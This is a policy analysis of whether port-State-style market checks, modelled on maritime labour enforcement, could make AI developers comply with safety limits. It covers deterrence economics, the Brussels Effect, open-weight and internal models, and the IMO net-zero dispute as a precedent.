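A clause adapted from Article V(7) would restrain AI developers only if checks on AI met the five conditions that make port inspection effective: the regulated thing must physically arrive, the breach must be visible there, refusal must leave the regulated party worse off than compliance, enough ports must act together, and the harm must come from the traffic that officers check. Even ships meet the second condition only partly, since officers often cannot see whether a crew is properly paid and rested.

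### Comparing ships with AI services, chips and goods

| Condition | Ships | AI services | AI chips | Goods made with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It must arrive | Yes, except ships that avoid strict ports | No, users connect over the internet | Yes, but only once | The goods arrive, the model does not |
| The breach must be visible | Cabins and papers yes, pay and rest often not | Behaviour in tests yes, training and internal use no | The buyer yes, later use no | Hardly ever |
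| Refusal must cost more than compliance | Yes, for ships that need the trade | Depends on foreign sales | Yes, for buyers with no other supplier | The manufacturer bears most of the cost |
| Enough ports must act together | Yes in Europe, less so elsewhere | One large market so far | A few producing countries are enough | No country checks |
| The harm must come from the checked traffic | Yes, the crew is on board | Yes for customers, no for internal use | Yes for training, less for use | Only indirectly |

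AI services are harder to keep out of a market than ships. A loaded tanker cannot enter Rotterdam unnoticed, and it has to come back for its next cargo. An AI service reaches its user as data from a server that may be on another continent, and someone whose country has blocked it can often connect through a foreign account. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products, and expect that export-control rules would have to develop to deal with it. Contracts and payments are easier to control. Because a hospital or bank needs an invoice, technical support and a supplier it can lawfully use, exclusion would stop most sales to large organisations even if many individuals got round it.

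Chips arrive physically, as ships do, but a port State that misses a fault on a ship may find it when the ship returns months later. An exporting State has little hold over a chip after delivery, unless the chip can report its location or the buyer still needs the seller's software.

Testing a model reveals some breaches as easily as inspecting a ship's galley reveals rotten food, but rare faults are harder to find. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one in every 10,000 requests for them. A test with 1,000 such requests would have less than a 10 per cent chance of producing a failure, but if users made 100,000 a day, the model would give about ten dangerous answers daily. Testing the finished model also can't show whether the developer skipped a safety review during training or uses a stronger version in-house.

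Seafarers live on the ship, so an officer who gets it repaired directly helps the people the rule protects. A check on AI sales protects customers in that market, but it helps people elsewhere only if the developer sells them the same version.

On this comparison, checks on AI services are the most like port inspection, although regulators would have to rely on contracts and payments, whereas port officers rely on the ship's arrival. Checks on chips suit limits on training better than limits on use. Checks on goods made with AI meet so few of the conditions that governments would do better to leave them out.

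### What exclusion would cost a developer

A shipowner who considers underpaying a crew can compare the money saved with the expected cost of a ban. A developer can make a similar comparison. Defection fails if

r × q > g

Here r is the share of the developer's revenue that comes from markets enforcing the limit, q is the chance that those markets exclude the developer, and g is the gain from ignoring the limit, as a share of the developer's total revenue. The figures below are illustrative.

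A hypothetical exporter earns €10 billion a year, 40 per cent of it from markets that enforce testing rules. Skipping the required tests and releasing its models earlier would bring in another €1 billion a year, or 10 per cent of revenue. If the chance of exclusion from those markets is 50 per cent, the expected annual loss is €2 billion (50 per cent of €4 billion), twice the gain. The exporter would break even at a 25 per cent chance of exclusion (€1 billion divided by €4 billion).

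A developer that serves only its home government has no revenue in the markets that enforce the limits. Its expected loss is zero even if exclusion from those markets is certain, so any gain makes defection worthwhile.

The table keeps the gain at 10 per cent of revenue and adds two developers between these extremes. The 15 per cent figure for a developer facing the EU alone is the lower bound on the EU's share of the world AI market in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022). The paper compared estimates based on AI spending, software sales and economic output, which ranged from 15 to 22 per cent.

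| Developer | Revenue from enforcing markets | Expected loss at a 50% chance of exclusion | Break-even chance of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter to several enforcing markets | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| Exporter whose only enforcing market is the EU | 15% | 7.5% | 67% |
| Mostly domestic company | 5% | 2.5% | None |
| Supplier to its home government only | 0% | 0% | None |

"None" means that the developer would gain more from defecting than it would lose from certain exclusion. On these figures, the EU alone could deter the second developer only if exclusion were more likely than not. A group of markets could deter the first developer with a much lower chance of exclusion. The Paris region's joint bans have the same advantage over Australia's bans.

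The gain from defecting is the most uncertain number. If a developer believed that a six-month lead would win it most of the world market, the gain might be 50 per cent of its revenue or more, and even a guaranteed loss of 40 per cent would not deter it. Shipowners rarely stand to gain so much, because underpaying a crew saves a company some money but does not win it most of the market.

Exclusion may also be unlikely. When Australia bars one bulk carrier, another can load the coal. If the EU excluded one of the few leading AI companies, European hospitals and businesses that had built their systems around its models would suffer too. Regulators might hesitate, and the developer would know it. The threat is more credible against a developer whose customers can easily switch to a competitor.

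The calculation also assumes that regulators would bar a developer from their market for ignoring the limit anywhere. If they check only the version sold in their market, the developer can sell a compliant version there and ignore the limit elsewhere.

### Whether EU rules change products elsewhere

Some companies would find it cheaper to sell the compliant version everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of EU rules the "Brussels Effect". Siegmann and Anderljung applied her work to the EU's draft AI Act. They forecast that parts of the Act were likely to have both a de facto effect, in which companies sell EU-compliant products in other countries though no law requires it, and a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rules.

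On their account, a company first decides whether the EU market is worth the cost of compliance, which depends mainly on the market's size and on how many customers the company would lose because of higher prices or weaker products. If it stays, it then decides whether to sell one version worldwide or keep a separate version for countries with laxer rules.

The exporter in the example earns €6 billion outside the enforcing markets. Suppose the compliant version would earn €120 million less there, because some customers prefer the unrestricted one, and cost €30 million more to run. If two versions need separate training and testing at €200 million a year, the company saves €50 million by selling the compliant version everywhere. If it can meet the rule by switching on a filter for European users for €5 million, it will keep two versions.

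Siegmann and Anderljung therefore look closely at when in development a company has to make a change. They call a change to a system's foundations "early forking". A rule about training data would require early forking and would tend to spread. A notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot is easy to add in one country only, so they expect rules requiring one to have very little effect abroad.

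A galley repaired to pass inspection in Rotterdam is still repaired when the ship reaches Lagos. Owners can more easily show inspectors one wage and pay another, as some have done by keeping two sets of accounts. Likewise, an AI rule will protect people outside the enforcing market if complying with it changes the system everywhere it is used, but it may not if a developer can comply in that market alone or only on paper.

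Privacy law provides the closest precedent. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, 58 per cent of popular websites gave American users the right both to erase their data and to move it elsewhere, according to research that Siegmann and Anderljung cite. Some of these sites may also have been responding to California's privacy law.

AI companies have adapted to European rules in several ways:

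- **Delay.** Apple released its AI features for American iPhones in October 2024 but did not bring them to iPhones in the EU until the following spring. It blamed EU competition law, not an AI rule.
- **Withholding.** Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, gave no rights to individuals or companies based in the EU, although Europeans could use products that others built with the models.
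- **Voluntary compliance.** By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

A case from January 2026 involved much smaller markets as well. After users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, and British regulators opened an investigation. X, the social network that hosts Grok, then announced that it would stop users worldwide from having Grok edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, but would block the generation of new images of that kind only in countries where they were illegal. Public outrage may have influenced the company as much as the threat of exclusion did.

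These cases are good evidence that large developers respond to the rules of markets they want to sell in, but much weaker evidence that foreign rules make a developer's models safer in the rest of the world. Delaying a model or withholding it from Europe protects European users at most, and signing a code does not show what a company has changed.

### Models that never reach a foreign market

A developer can make money from a powerful model, or use it to help build its successor, without selling it to anyone. It can run the model on its own servers for research, trading or software, where a market check could miss it. Port officers don't have this problem, because a merchant ship has to enter ports to earn money.

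Regulators in enforcing markets could judge the company as well as the product. Under the Paris MoU, faults on one ship already raise the risk score of every ship under the same manager. Similarly, a regulator could refuse all of a developer's products if the developer broke safety rules in its internal work. This would reach companies that depend on foreign sales, which now include most developers of the most advanced models.

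Inspectors in the country where an AI system is sold could not see a breach at the developer's premises abroad. They would need audits at those premises, reports from employees, or a home regulator they trusted. Refusing market access because of conduct abroad would also be harder to defend under trade law.

The reply does not work for a government's own models, which AI laws often leave out. The EU AI Act excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that similar exemptions recur across the countries it studies. Governments often regulate those uses through unpublished rules, so an outsider cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist.

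Trager and colleagues left military and intelligence AI out of their proposal because they expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector, where most advanced development happens, and thought arms control would progress more slowly. They also hoped civilian regulation could be used to test methods that might later apply to armed forces. That order is reasonable, but it leaves governments' own systems unchecked in the meantime.

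Openly released models escape market checks in a different way. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safety training and run the model in a country with no rules. Trager and colleagues point out that using an advanced model takes far less computing power than building one, so many companies and States can use a model that only a few could have trained. They also warn that thieves may copy models that developers meant to keep private.

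Market checks still have some value after an open release. Large models need expensive servers, and most businesses prefer to rent them from a cloud company, which a regulator can order to stop offering the model. Before the release, a government could threaten to exclude the developer's other products from its market. Meta, for example, earns most of its revenue from advertising and would have a lot to lose in Europe. A developer with little to sell abroad could ignore the threat, and no later penalty would recall the copies people had already downloaded. A government that considers a model too dangerous to publish therefore has to act before publication, normally in the developer's home country.

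### Developers with a large home market

A developer in a very large country may not need foreign customers. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU's rules were less likely to change products in China, because the dominant Chinese technology companies mostly did not operate abroad and those that did already sold separate versions there. They wrote before DeepSeek and other Chinese developers attracted many foreign users, so some Chinese companies now have more to lose from losing access to foreign markets. But a home government that values its AI industry could make up the loss with contracts or subsidies, much as Russia has offered its flag and ports to tankers that other countries turn away.

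Chip controls could add pressure on a developer that does not need foreign customers, but they would achieve less if it could get equivalent chips at home or smuggle them in. States enforcing the market checks could also recruit more members, putting a larger share of exporting developers' revenue at risk. Neither measure gives market checks much influence over a company that a powerful State is determined to protect.

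That State may also refuse to join the regime. Trager and colleagues observe that the major powers all wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, which made international inspections easier to agree on. Their interests in AI diverge more, because each has companies whose lead it wants to protect. But they all want to keep small groups from obtaining dangerous capabilities, for instance through openly released models, so they may agree on that more easily than on limits to their own development.

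### The dispute over net-zero shipping

The United States stayed out of the Maritime Labour Convention without trying to stop other countries from enforcing it. Cooperation becomes much harder when a powerful State works against a common rule, as the current dispute over ships' greenhouse gas emissions shows.

In 2023 the members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) agreed to aim for net-zero emissions from international shipping by about 2050. In April 2025 they approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, according to gCaptain's *IMO delays adoption of global shipping carbon tax by one year*. The framework would have set falling limits on emissions from ships' fuel. A ship over the limit would have had to buy "remedial units", and the money would have gone to a fund to help developing countries adopt cleaner shipping. The framework was an amendment to the pollution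 treaty MARPOL, which has its own rule of no more favourable treatment, so ships should not have been able to avoid the limits easily by changing flag.

The United States left the talks that month and threatened countries that supported the framework. *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025), an analysis by the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond, traces how the threats escalated. In April the government warned of "reciprocal measures". In August four departments repeated its opposition in a joint statement. Shortly before the decisive meeting in October, the government listed possible penalties, including visa restrictions, sanctions, port fees and limits on access to American ports. It was thus prepared to use port access, the main tool for enforcing common rules at sea, to punish countries that supported a common rule.

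On 17 October 2025 the members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn the decision for a year. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Liberia among the opponents. China, Brazil, Britain and the European Union supported adoption, though Greece, Cyprus and Malta threatened to break with the rest of the EU. Supporters feared that a narrow victory would not last, because States with more than half of registered tonnage could overturn the decision by objecting in writing. Liberia and Panama alone register roughly a third of world capacity.

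The framework then recovered some support. At the IMO's session in April and May 2026, 59 countries backed it as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. Five countries had returned to supporting it and ten had moved from abstention to support, while two had moved in the opposite direction. *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the United States claimed Liberia and Panama as partners in its effort to have alternatives considered.

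Despite that majority, the IMO chose in December 2026 not to reconvene the meeting that could have adopted the framework. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, feared that forcing a decision would make the rules harder to implement. Members instead agreed on the outline of a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. According to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*, any carbon price would start in 2029 at the earliest, and ships might first have to comply in 2030.

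The year of delay also gave opponents the chance to rewrite the rule, and the new outline is weaker. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces two levels of emissions targets with one, which would split into two at an unspecified date. The earlier draft would have made companies that missed their targets pay into the fund. Under the new text, they could instead invest in projects to cut shipping emissions, and possibly earn a return.

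The International Chamber of Shipping supported the framework, as it had supported the Maritime Labour Convention, but an industry's wish for one set of rules was evidently not enough this time. Liberia and Panama, which had ratified the Convention early, opposed the framework. Cost may be part of the reason, since the framework would have affected every large ship's fuel bill. Liberia wanted the rules to take account of whether cleaner fuels were available and affordable, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). American pressure may also have played a part, but the votes alone cannot show how much each contributed.

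Governments that tried to exclude unsafe AI models could expect similar pressure. Many of the largest developers are American, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A small country that buys its chips and cloud computing from the United States would have strong reasons not to exclude an American model, even one that had failed safety tests.

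One advantage of a market check over the Net-Zero Framework is that it does not need a worldwide vote. The EU and Britain already have similar emissions rules for shipping, as cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* notes, and the EU applies its rules to foreign ships that call at its ports. German shipowners complain that these rules distort competition, since companies trading mainly with Europe bear more of the cost than those trading mainly elsewhere. Still, the EU has been able to act while the IMO could not. For AI, this favours starting with one or two large markets and adding members later, provided those markets can withstand retaliation.

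### Which limits suit market checks

Market checks suit limits that a regulator can test in the product and that apply to developers with substantial foreign sales.

| Limit on AI | Fit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold abroad must refuse dangerous requests | Good | A regulator can test them, and exclusion costs sales |
| Developers must label AI-generated content | Good within the market | A separate local version is cheap |
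| Developers must test models and protect the weights before release | Fair | Regulators need evidence from the developer's premises |
| Developers may not train models above a certain size | Poor | The breach comes before any sale, so chip controls fit better |
| Developers may not publish certain weights | Poor | Exclusion cannot recall the copies |
| Companies must restrict their internal use of AI | Poor | Outsiders rarely see the breach |
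| States must keep certain decisions in human hands | Very poor | Nothing enters a foreign market |

The last limit would apply if a government allowed an AI system to choose military targets or decide asylum claims. Such a government earns no foreign revenue from the system and decides what to disclose about it. The people affected may be its own citizens or its enemies, and a foreign market regulator cannot protect either group as customers.

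The spread of EU rules abroad has not filled this gap. Siegmann and Anderljung report that China's 2021 law on personal information protected citizens from companies much as European law does, but not from the State. They expected any copying of EU rules on AI to leave out limits on the State too.

If a government has to buy its AI systems abroad, the supplier's country can block sales for such uses. The most capable States can build their own. Their rivals would also have the greatest fear of falling behind if they slowed their own decisions by keeping people in charge. Limits of this kind need direct agreement between the governments concerned, with some way for each to check that the others are complying.
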